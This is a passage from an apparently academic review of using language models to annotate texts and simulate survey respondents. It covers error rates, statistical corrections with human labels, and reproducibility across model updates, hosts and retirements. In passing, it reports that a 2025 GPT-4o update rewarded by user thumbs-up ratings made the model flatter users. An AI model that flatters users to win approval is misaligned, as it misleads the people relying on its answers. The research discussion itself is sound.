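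Nakamura and colleagues used a different annotating model to re-run a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The original study found that the five permanent members of the Security Council do so more often and small island states less often. Its definition requires both the language of existential threat and a suggestion that the matter belongs to the Security Council. One speech called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Council, so a careful coder could defend either label.

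The researchers read 200 of the 4,525 speech segments and judged 24 of them ambiguous. That much ambiguity was enough for a different choice of defensible labels to reverse the sign of a coefficient. A regression on the models' majority labels and a standard correction based on human labels both gave a much narrower range for the coefficient, because they assign only one label to each segment. The study with the strongest argument that models code as well as people therefore also shows how easily a conclusion can depend on the labels.

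The bounds are deliberately pessimistic because they allow for every ambiguous text to fall on the side that changes the result most, which is unlikely in practice. With many ambiguous texts, they become too wide to be useful. Clarifying the codebook first narrows them.

Comparing models also won't catch errors that all the models share, which only the sample that people read can reveal. The five best model versions all mislabeled the same 298 congressional tweets, about a tenth of the total. Because the only labels were civil and uncivil, the five agreed on every one of these tweets, so no disagreement would have flagged them. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained on human labels from the same dataset, got 182 of them right, so many were probably not ambiguous.

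### Post-training as one possible cause

All these reanalyses replace one model with another, so post-training is only one of several possible causes of the differences. Yang and Wang suggest that the behaviour that makes a model agreeable to users may introduce errors related to the variables in a study, but they did not test this.

Post-training could affect a study's measurements in several ways. A model trained to encourage users might avoid giving children's essays low marks, which could hide part of a programme's benefit. Raters' ideas of politeness could affect which politicians' tweets a model labels uncivil. Developers also train assistants in how to describe their own abilities, which might influence the assistants' ratings of what AI can do in a job.

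Other causes are just as plausible. In the literacy trial, the lowest estimates came from Olmo 3 7B for social studies and Llama 3.1 8B for science. Both models are small and may be poor at marking essays. The two gpt-oss models agreed about Russian television despite a roughly sixfold difference in size, but they come from the same developer and could share pretraining data as well as post-training methods.

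If post-training shifts all assistants' annotations in the same direction, swapping one assistant for another will not reveal it. This could explain why all ten combinations of model and prompt gave the same wrong sign on the congressional tweets, but so could similar pretraining data. RoBERTa came close to the human result without any training as an assistant, but it had learned from the human labels, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

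Comparing matched versions of one model could separate them. Olmo 3, which gave the lowest estimate for the social studies essays, has a public base model and versions from the later training stages that are also public. Researchers could have each version score the same essays and see at which stage, if any, the estimated effect of the programme changes. The prompt would include a few marked examples so that the base model can follow the task.

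## Thirty-seven coding tasks repeated with 18 models, and repair with human labels

Re-running a single study can show that a model's labels may reverse a conclusion, but not how often they do. To estimate this, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models repeat each task with at least five prompts, which produced 13 million labels.

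They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

All 18 models were instruction-tuned, so comparing them is a very large model swap and can't show how much of the error comes from post-training.

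### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any case in which the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. The name recalls p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but the term also covers researchers who make one reasonable choice that happens to give a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error.

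| Error | Result with human labels | Result with model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Type II (missed effect) | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction |
| Type M (wrong size) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the same direction, but larger or smaller |

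The overall risk is the average of two rates and does not include Type M errors. The first rate is how often the model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion when the human labels show no difference, and the second is how often they do when the human labels show a difference. For GPT-4o these rates are 26 and 36 per cent, so the overall risk is 31 per cent.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
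|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The smallest Llama model did barely better than random labels. Increasing the size from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by 14 percentage points, but increasing it from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only 5. Today's leading models are much more capable and may do better, but the study gives no reason to expect the risk to disappear.

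The false positives are the best evidence that the models' errors were not random. Random labels seldom produced a false difference, because random mistakes affect both groups alike. The models produced one about a quarter of the time or more, so their errors must often have differed between the groups. Some of the groupings made such differences likely. About half the hypotheses split the texts by a keyword, by length or at random rather than by something like the author's party. If the word "economy" affects a model's labels, the model will make different errors on texts that contain it.

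Even when models found a real difference in the right direction, their estimates of its size were off by 41 to 77 per cent on average, depending on the model. GPT-4o's estimate was within 10 per cent of the true size for only 2.7 per cent of the differences it correctly detected.

### What the yardstick counts as an error

The study counts a conclusion as wrong when its statistical significance differs from that of the result with human labels. If the p-value is 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with the model's labels, this counts as an error, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Such borderline cases matter because the false positive rate approached 70 per cent when the human result was just short of significance.

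Baumann and colleagues therefore also tested whether the two coefficients differed significantly from each other. They did in 58 to 66 per cent of the cases counted as wrong, depending on the model. In the other 34 to 42 per cent, the model's estimate was not significantly different from the human one. The coefficients also differed significantly in 21 to 28 per cent of the cases counted as right, so this way of counting misses some errors.

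The human labels are also open to doubt, as the re-run studies showed. To deal with this, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. They compared the models with random labels but not with a second team of human coders. A second team would also have reached some different conclusions, so using a model instead of people does not account for all of the 31 per cent.

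### Task, accuracy and prompt

To find out what makes a wrong conclusion more likely, Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to all 1.4 million results. It explained 15 per cent of the variation. The table breaks down the explained variation.

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the analysis found a significant difference | 57% |
| Coding task | 21% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10% |
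| Accuracy of the labels (F1 score) | 8% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt, and its level of detail | 0.1% |

The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent for some tasks on ideology and framing.

Prompt wording may still matter despite the tiny figure for prompts. The regression included only whether a prompt had examples and whether it was short or detailed. It also held accuracy constant, although a better prompt would help mainly by raising accuracy. A model's F1 score differed by more than 10 points on average between its best and worst prompts. The result does show that adding examples or detail to a prompt gives little protection against wrong conclusions beyond any gain in accuracy. Even high accuracy does not guarantee correct conclusions, since one set of labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong ones half the time.

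The choice of prompt and model matters more when researchers report selectively. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Anyone who tries many combinations and reports only one that gave the desired result can support almost any claim, and readers could not tell the published paper from an honest one. Readers need to know how many combinations the researchers tried and whether they fixed their choice in advance.

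### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

Researchers can remove the bias without knowing which errors the model makes or why. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for this, design-based supervised learning (DSL), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. The model labels every text. Call its label Ŷ, which is 1 if the text belongs to the category and 0 if not.
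2. The researcher draws a random sample in which each text has a known probability π of selection, and experts label the sampled texts. Call the expert's label Y.
3. For each text in the sample, the researcher replaces Ŷ with Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ)/π. All other texts keep Ŷ.
4. The researcher runs the planned analysis on these new values.

Suppose the model misses a hateful post, so that Y − Ŷ = 1, and that π = 0.05. The post has a 5 per cent chance of entering the sample, where it receives a correction of 1/0.05 = 20. It has a 95 per cent chance of staying out and receiving none. Its average correction is 0.05 × 20 = 1, exactly the size of the error. In general,

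average value = Ŷ + π × (Y − Ŷ)/π = Y

The model's label cancels out, so the correction works whether the error came from post-training, pretraining data or a bad prompt. Because the correction is right on average for every text, it is also right on average within each party, country or year. This removes the differential error that biases regression coefficients.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts and marks 30 per cent of them as hateful. Experts label a random 500, so π = 0.05. They find that the model missed 60 hateful posts (12 per cent of the sample) and flagged 20 harmless ones (4 per cent).

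| Posts in the sample | Number | Ŷ | Y | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and expert agree | 420 | 0 or 1 | same as Ŷ | Ŷ |
| Model missed a hateful post | 60 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Model flagged a harmless post | 20 | 1 | 0 | −19 |

No real label is 20 or −19, but the analysis uses only averages. The corrected total is 3,000 + 60 × 20 − 20 × 20 = 3,800 posts, or 38 per cent.

The 500 expert labels alone would also give an estimate of about 38 per cent, so the model only adds precision. The uncertainty of the corrected figure depends on how much the model's errors vary. The error is 1 for 12 per cent of the posts, −1 for 4 per cent and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. The variance of the expert labels is 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236. Dividing each variance by 500, multiplying by 0.95 because the sample covers 5 per cent of the collection, and taking the square root gives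 a standard error of 0.017 for the corrected figure and 0.021 for the expert labels alone. Without the model, the researcher would need about 750 expert labels to reach the same precision.

With a worse model, this simple correction would be less precise than the expert labels alone. If the model had missed 20 per cent of the posts and wrongly flagged 12 per cent, the variance of its errors would be 0.314, well above 0.236. The full version of DSL reduces this problem by using the expert labels to train a second, smaller model, which predicts Y from Ŷ and other information about the text. It then replaces Ŷ with that prediction. If the language model's labels are uninformative, the second model can learn to give them little weight. The researcher trains the second model on one part of the sample and applies it to another, so that no text's prediction depends on its own expert label.

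Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 coding tasks, using labels from the open model Flan-UL2 and 100 expert labels per task. For four of the tasks, the table gives the typical error in the estimated share of a category, in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels alone | Expert labels alone | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
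| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL removed nearly all the bias, but with the less accurate labels it was barely better than using the expert labels alone. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for DSL.

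DSL's guarantee weakens when the sample of expert labels is very small. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), which supplied the 17 tasks, reports that with 25 expert labels, DSL's intervals contained the true value more than 86 per cent of the time. That is high for so few labels, but below the intended 95 per cent.

The sample must also be random. Researchers may sample some kinds of text more heavily, as long as they know each text's probability of selection and that probability is never zero. If they label the easiest or most recent texts, the average correction no longer equals the average error. The 2023 version of DSL also requires the whole collection to be available from the start, and it corrects a text-based variable only when that variable is the outcome of the regression. Because DSL moves the estimate towards the expert labels, it reproduces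 any bias in them.

### The price in missed effects

A confidence interval that reflects the real uncertainty is often wide, and a study with wide intervals misses real effects. Baumann and colleagues measured this drawback by testing 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Some used only the human labels, some replaced the model's labels with human ones where both existed, and some applied a statistical correction such as DSL.

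Simple substitution left the false positive rate at 30 to 38 per cent, because nearly all the labels still came from the model. With 100 human labels and no model, the rate was about 10 per cent. DSL also lowered it substantially. Confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, reduced it to the intended 5 per cent. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simple substitution.

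Baumann and colleagues say that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels. Adding model labels makes a significance test more likely to detect any difference between groups, including a false one created by the model's errors. Suppose that 30 per cent of the posts in each of two groups are hateful, but the model's errors make the rate in one group appear to be 32 per cent. With 50,000 posts in each group, that false difference is nearly seven standard errors wide, so it will almost certainly be statistically significant.

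With 50 human labels in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points. The test will rarely give a false positive, but it will also rarely detect a real difference. If the true rates were 30 and 40 per cent, it would detect the difference less than one time in five. A low false positive rate, which random labels also had, is therefore weak evidence that a small sample is adequate.

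With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20 per cent, lower on average than with any method that used model labels. This result is less favourable to DSL than the tests by Egami and colleagues, where DSL was slightly more precise than expert labels alone. The two studies measured different things, and a small gain in precision may change few significance decisions. The corrections can also be unstable when the sample contains few examples of a rare category.

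Baumann and colleagues suggest simple substitution for researchers who worry most about missing effects. That seems a poor trade-off, because about a third of the comparisons with no real difference would come out as significant. Labelling more texts by hand reduces both kinds of error.

### Combining several models

The width of the corrected interval depends on which model the researcher chose. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call this a precision lottery and illustrate it with the congressional tweets on which all ten combinations of model and prompt had reversed the human result. DSL brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the coefficient from the full set of human labels. But when it used human labels for only 10 per cent of the tweets, the 95 per cent interval was 0.46 wide with the worst combination and 0.30 wide with the best. The same human labels without a model gave an interval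 0.25 wide.

They propose an ensemble of three open models: Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Each model labels every tweet, and a logistic regression fitted to human-labelled tweets combines the three labels into one probability. For instance, if 55 per cent of the tweets that only Gemma and Llama label uncivil really are uncivil, the ensemble assigns 0.55 to each such tweet. DSL then uses this probability as Ŷ.

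The ensemble made the estimate 23 per cent more precise than the best single combination did, and the researcher did not have to guess which combination was best. The ensemble's advantage was smaller on the other two datasets, about political threats and campaign advertisements. On the tweets, though, its interval was only about as narrow as the one from the human labels alone. It recovered the precision lost by using a single model's labels, but the three models together added almost no precision beyond that of the human labels.

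The test may also slightly overstate the ensemble's advantage, because Timoneda and Vallejo Vera learned the weights from half of the full human-labelled dataset, far more labels than the researcher in their simulation would have. The regression has only a few coefficients, so a smaller sample would probably work nearly as well. Some of the gain may also come from replacing hard labels of 0 and 1 with probabilities, which a researcher could do with one model.

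An ensemble preserves any mistakes that the three models share, so it does not remove bias by itself. The estimate still depends on the random sample of human labels to be valid.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend that researchers who can label a large training set train RoBERTa on it and use the trained model instead of the language models. A researcher using an average language model with DSL would have to hand-label 18.8 per cent of the collection, instead of 10 per cent, to get an interval as narrow as RoBERTa's. This comparison does not count the labels needed to train RoBERTa.

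### Simulated participants: exploration and confirmation

The same reasoning applies when a model simulates study participants instead of coding texts. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways to make simulated participants more trustworthy. Researchers can try to make the model's answers more human-like by improving the prompt, adding personal details, changing the temperature or training the model further, or they can accept that the answers are imperfect and correct the estimate with data from real participants.

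Better prompts can be enough for exploration when a study with people will follow. A simulated pilot can reveal a confusing instruction or a broken branch in a questionnaire, or help a team choose which messages to test. If the simulation is wrong, the team wastes some effort or overlooks a good message, but it does not publish a false finding.

Even for exploration, a significant result in a simulation may mean very little. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui, Li and Zhou's replication of 156 experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also showed significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate ideas work. At those rates, the simulation would show significant effects for about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. About 10 per cent of the ideas that passed this screening would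 work, the same share as before. Ranking ideas by predicted effect size can be more useful, since GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with real effects in the study by Hewitt and colleagues.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers need human data from the new study for confirmatory work, where the simulated result is itself the evidence for a claim about people. Training leakage may explain why a model matched people in earlier experiments, and even small differential errors would bias the estimated effect. Researchers can rule out such errors only by comparing the model's answers with people's answers in the new study, and they can then use the human answers to correct the estimate.

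One such correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI). For an average, it is

estimate = H − λ(M₁ − M₂)

H is the average answer of the human participants, M₁ is the model's average prediction for those same people, and M₂ is its average prediction for a much larger group from the same population. Suppose that 100 people give a policy an average rating of 52 out of 100, while the model predicts 60 for them and 57 for the larger group. The model's predictions are too favourable, but this error cancels out when 57 is subtracted from 60. The difference suggests that the 100 people happen to be 3 points more supportive than the population. With λ = 1, which makes PPI equivalent to the simple form of DSL for an average, the estimate is 52 − 3 = 49.

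The weight λ sets how much the model's predictions count in the estimate. Researchers choose the value that makes the estimate most precise. If the predictions are useless, that value is 0 and the estimate is simply the human average. How much the predictions can improve precision depends on r, their correlation with people's answers. With the best λ and an unlimited number of predictions, n human participants give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) participants would without the model.

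| Correlation between predictions and answers | What 100 participants are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

Gains in practice have been near the top of this table. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. Hullman and colleagues point out that better models may not help much, because people's answers are hard to predict. The same person often answers the same question differently on another day.

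Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared better simulation with statistical correction. They used three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court, with four models and 100 human answers per question. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value, and the change in the number of human answers the sample is equivalent to.

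| Simulation method | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, best λ | Change in sample's worth, λ = 1 | Change in sample's worth, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details in the prompt | 56% | 11% | 4% | −32% | +4% |
| Persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | −36% | +7% |
| Further training on the same survey | 35% | 7% | 3% | −37% | +2% |
| Further training on other opinion surveys | 86% | 19% | 3% | −43% | +1% |

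A richer persona barely improved the uncorrected estimates, while 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ reduced the error to about 5 per cent or less with every method. With λ fixed at 1, the correction lost about a third or more of the value of the human answers because it gave poor predictions too much weight. Krsteski and colleagues also found that when human answers are scarce, researchers should keep most of them for the correction and use few or none to train the model.

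The largest gain for any single question was 14 per cent, so 100 people plus a simulation were equivalent to at most 114 people. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data for a reliable correction would be just as happy to use those data alone. A 14 per cent gain may justify the extra work in an expensive health trial, but for a short online survey it would often be easier to recruit 14 more people.

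Post-training can limit these gains even though the correction removes the bias that post-training causes. If a model gives almost every simulated respondent the same answer, as GPT-4.1-mini did on racial diversity, its predictions contain hardly any information about who disagrees. The best λ is then close to 0, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human participants.

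## Repeating a study after the model has been updated or withdrawn

With enough human labels, a researcher can correct the errors of whatever model coded the texts. But someone who repeats the study two years later with the same texts, prompt and code may get different labels, for any of four reasons.

| Reason | What differs between the runs | Role of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The words drawn from the same probabilities | None, though it affects how concentrated the probabilities are |
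| Silent update | The model, or the software around it, under the same name | Possible, but outsiders usually cannot tell |
| New version | The model, under a new name or date | Almost always involved, often along with new pretraining |
| Withdrawal | The original is gone, so the researcher must use another model | Comes in with the replacement |

A company can silently update a chat product without changing the model's parameters. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a commercial chat product also contains hidden instructions, output filters and sometimes a web search or a memory of the user's past conversations. If the company tightens a filter, a hate speech study may lose more posts to refusals.

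*Out of One, Many*, the founding study of silicon samples, used the original GPT-3, which is among the retired models that Michaelov and colleagues mention. That version had little alignment training. Anyone who repeats the study with a current commercial assistant therefore changes the amount of post-training along with everything else about the model, and cannot tell which change is responsible if the result differs.

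### Random sampling and temperature zero

Random variation between runs can affect a downstream estimate much less than a model update does. Suppose a model labels each of 10,000 borderline posts hateful with a probability of 30 per cent. Many individual labels will change from one run to the next, but the share of posts labelled hateful will typically move by only about half a percentage point. If an update raises the probability to 35 per cent, the share rises by about 5 points, and labelling more posts does not reduce that shift.

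Post-training can make a model look more reliable. If a model has a 70 per cent probability of labelling a post "hateful", two runs agree on the label 58 per cent of the time. If post-training raises that probability to 95 per cent, they agree about 90 per cent of the time, even though the post is just as borderline as before.

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains why a model's output may vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. Language models run on graphics processors, which add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can affect the last digits. On an ordinary computer, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. When two labels are almost equally probable, a difference that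 small can change which one the model writes.

According to the same paper, forcing exact repeatability also makes the computation considerably slower, and a temperature of zero often gives worse output than a slightly higher one. Economic historians have long relied on data that research assistants extracted by hand, which nobody could regenerate exactly either.

*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) argues that the ideal object of measurement is the model's whole probability distribution, so randomness is not a flaw. Researchers can read those probabilities directly from some open models. A researcher who records "hateful, 0.70" instead of sampling a single label gets nearly the same number every time and can still see that the post was borderline.

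### The same survey in April, June and July 2023

*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) provides an early case of a changing model. Bisbee et al. had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as American survey respondents and ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. Each prompt gave a person's age, race, gender, education, income and party, and the model rated feelings towards groups such as Muslims or conservatives from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The paper's supplement, *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, lists 1,440 profiles, 16 groups and 20 ratings of each group per profile, so a complete run has 460,800 ratings. OpenAI upgraded the default version of the model on 25 June, between the second and third runs.

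Bisbee et al. fitted lines predicting the June and July ratings from the April ones. The lines were 4.6 + 0.93x for June and 19 + 0.75x for July, where x is the April rating. The table shows the predictions from both lines for three April ratings.

| April | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| 90 | 88.3 | 86.5 |

A simulated partisan who rated one party at 90 and the other at 10 in April, a gap of 80 points, had a gap of 60 in July. A political scientist who took these data at face value would have reported that hostility between the parties fell by a quarter in three months.

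A slope below 1 does not by itself show that the model changed. Some April ratings were extreme by chance, and a second draw from the same model would tend to be less extreme. This may fully explain the June slope, which Bisbee et al. could not distinguish from the result of randomly resampling the April data. The July slope was much flatter.

In the supplement, however, Bisbee et al. report that the April and July ratings were almost uncorrelated within each party, and they conclude that the flatter line is due more to these weak correlations than to any real moderation. But weak correlations would not make the ratings warmer overall, and 48 per cent were higher in July than in April, while only 27 per cent were lower. Some differences were as large as 50 points. So the distribution of answers did change, even if the fitted line exaggerates how much milder the extremes became.

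Bisbee et al. suggest that further RLHF may have kept the model from giving the coldest answers, or that OpenAI may have added new training material. The change to warmer answers resembles the shift towards favourable answers that some matched pairs show on personality and values questionnaires. But two versions of a closed product are not a matched pair, so the cause remains unknown.

Code in the supplement requests the model as "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name without a date, so the same code could reach a different model after the upgrade. In June, before the upgrade, the format of the replies changed, and as a result the researchers recorded no data for one of the groups.

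A lower temperature would have made the runs more alike, but it would also have made the sample worse. Even at a temperature of 1, the simulated answers in the main study were on average only 40 per cent as variable as those of real respondents, and the supplement shows that every reduction in temperature made them less variable still.

### Coding tasks repeated over several months

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) raised the same concern about annotation in *Replication for Language Models*. As Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe the design, Barrie and colleagues gave the same model the same coding tasks over several months, and separately repeated a task many times and averaged the output. Both exercises showed substantial variation, enough to affect downstream estimates and their statistical significance. They also found sizeable differences when they ran the tasks with different models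 and versions.

For comparison, Barrie and colleagues also had crowd workers code in repeated rounds over several months. The language models varied more from round to round than the crowd did, except for a Llama model installed on the researchers' own machines, which varied less. They conclude that nobody can exactly regenerate a proprietary model's output, and that the result depends on a tool that may disappear. Crowd coding has only the first weakness, because new workers on another platform tend to produce similar averages.

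Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but object to the comparison with people. Barrie and colleagues measured variation across several models but used a single pool of crowd workers for the human labels, which will vary less. A fair test would compare several models with several pools of people, such as three new research assistants each month, or assistants trained by different teams. Nobody knows whether the human labels would look as stable in that test.

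The objection is valid for the claim that models differ more than people do. It is weaker against the month-to-month results, because the researchers compared each model, and the crowd, with its own earlier results. Llama, which was run from a saved copy, also did not show the instability, which suggests that much of it came from how companies serve and update their models.

### Judging a replication by a distribution

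If researchers can't expect identical output, they need another way to decide whether a replication has succeeded. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose treating each run as one draw from a distribution. The original researchers run the task several times and report the average and spread of the F1 score, the number of texts whose labels change, and the regression coefficient. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average.

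In their own runs on the campaign advertisements, the open model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Two standard deviations either side of the average gives a range from about 0.511 to 0.515. A rerun that scored 0.53 would fall outside this range, which would be a warning that something in the set-up had changed.

The same rule works badly once the original model is gone. A replacement that scored 0.60 would fail the test because it performed better than the original. The test would also be too easy to pass if the original's scores had varied widely. If its three runs had scored 0.45, 0.51 and 0.57, the accepted range would be 0.39 to 0.63, and many models would fall within it. For a replacement, researchers need margins based on how much difference would matter to the study's conclusion, not on how much the original model's scores varied.

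Researchers need to compare the regression coefficients separately because, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn, the F1 score can stay the same between runs while a few influential texts change labels.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Post-training can change a model's behaviour while its name stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more flattering towards users. Three days later, OpenAI began to restore the earlier version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

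Anyone who collected data through ChatGPT that weekend used a different instrument from the week before. The episode does not show how much the results of any coding task or simulated survey would have shifted, because flattery in conversation may have little effect on whether a model labels a tweet uncivil.

Michaelov and colleagues cite research on an earlier pair of updates, though the task was not from social science. Performance at telling whether a number is prime differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model can change this much without gaining or losing any knowledge of arithmetic, for example if it starts answering "not prime" instead of "prime" when it is unsure. A similar change in the default answer for borderline posts would alter an estimate of how common hate speech is.

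Developers sometimes announce changes to what they train models to do. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The document replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Such announcements are a good occasion for researchers who use these companies' models to re-run a validation sample, although both documents set out aims and neither is evidence that any research result has changed.

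### Dated versions and open weights

The easiest precaution is to request a dated version. GPT-4o, for example, came in versions dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, and the plain name "GPT-4o" could point to a different one after each release. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn in particular against names that contain "latest", because the model behind them changes without notice.

Researchers can repeat a study on a dated version of a model only as long as the company keeps that version available, and both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime number comparison are now gone. Michaelov and colleagues write that a provider could largely solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, committing to keep it available for a reasonable period, and assuring them that it had not changed. They know of no provider that does all this.

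Researchers can save an open-weight model and run it for as long as they have suitable hardware. They should keep their own copy, because a developer can replace or remove the public one. An open model also lets them avoid the hidden instructions and filters of a commercial product.

However, Bisbee et al. note that running an open model takes more programming skill than sending requests to a company, and that researchers without access to a GPU cluster have to rent one. Many therefore pay a hosting company to run the model for them, sometimes through a routing service, which passes each request to one of several hosts.

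Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, show that using a routing service can undo much of the reproducibility that open weights offer. They used the service OpenRouter to have eight open models, hosted by 33 providers, classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for about a million classifications in all. Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that received the same label all 100 times ranged from 26 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. On their own hardware at a temperature of zero, the share was 100 per cent.

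Always choosing the same host would not have solved the problem, because for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts. A plausible explanation is that a busy host processes many customers' requests together, so the order of the additions on its GPUs depends on who else is using the machine. Researchers with a machine to themselves can keep those conditions constant. Some hosts may also store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, which could explain differences between hosts.

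These percentages may understate how stable the labels are. A sentence that receives its usual label 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of receiving it 100 times in a row. If such rare changes were unrelated to the variables in a study, they would hardly affect its estimates.

Differences between the hosts' errors could seriously bias the results if the researcher coded the texts in order. If the service sent all the Labour manifestos to one host and, an hour later, all the Conservative ones to another, any difference between the hosts would look like a difference between the parties. Coding the texts in random order would turn most of this bias into noise, at no extra cost.

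### Choosing a backup before the model disappears

Researchers who prefer a closed model can choose an open one as a backup while both are available. They run both models on the same human-coded texts, and if the open model matches the human codes as well as the closed one does, later researchers can use it after the closed model is withdrawn.

It is hard to decide what counts as a backup model doing as well as the original. Suppose that, of 200 human-coded texts, the original alone codes 20 correctly, the backup alone codes 10 correctly, and the two are both right or both wrong on the rest. The original is 5 percentage points more accurate, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A researcher could therefore report no detectable difference and adopt the backup, even though it was less accurate on these texts. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy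 in advance and use enough texts to rule out a larger one.

Equal accuracy is not enough either. In the re-run study of Russian television, models that seemed similarly capable produced coefficients with opposite signs. The backup model should therefore code the full collection, or a large random part of it, so that the researcher can also compare the downstream estimates. This has to happen before the company withdraws the original model, because afterwards the researcher will have only the labels they saved from it.

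The prompt makes it harder to compare the replacement model with the original. Argyle, Busby and colleagues observe in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) that a prompt that works well with one model often does not work well with another. A researcher who keeps the old prompt may underrate the replacement, and one who writes a new prompt changes both the model and the prompt at once. Running the replacement with both prompts at least shows how much of the difference comes from the wording.

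Argyle and colleagues also advise finding out why a model fails before drawing conclusions from the failure. The task may be beyond the model, the prompt may be poor, or post-training may cause refusals and distortions on a task the model could otherwise do. After an update, the remedy depends on the cause. If the new version refuses to code posts that the old one coded, an open model with different post-training may work. If it misreads the codebook, a clearer prompt is worth trying first.

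### A frozen model can be repeatably wrong

Freezing a model preserves its errors. In Kotte's audit, Mistral labelled about 75 per cent of the tweets hateful, while people had labelled 43 per cent hateful. Anyone with a saved copy of that model and the same set-up could get the 75 per cent again in ten years, and it would still be wrong by the human standard. The Gemma runs on campaign advertisements varied by only 0.002, but their F1 score was only about 0.51.

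Perfect repeatability can be a sign of a poor measurement. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) tested models on a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus if it is exactly one less than the other player's request. GPT-4's answers averaged 19.00 with a standard deviation of zero in both April and October 2024. The result replicated exactly, but people playing this game choose a range of numbers, which a model that always answers 19 cannot reproduce.

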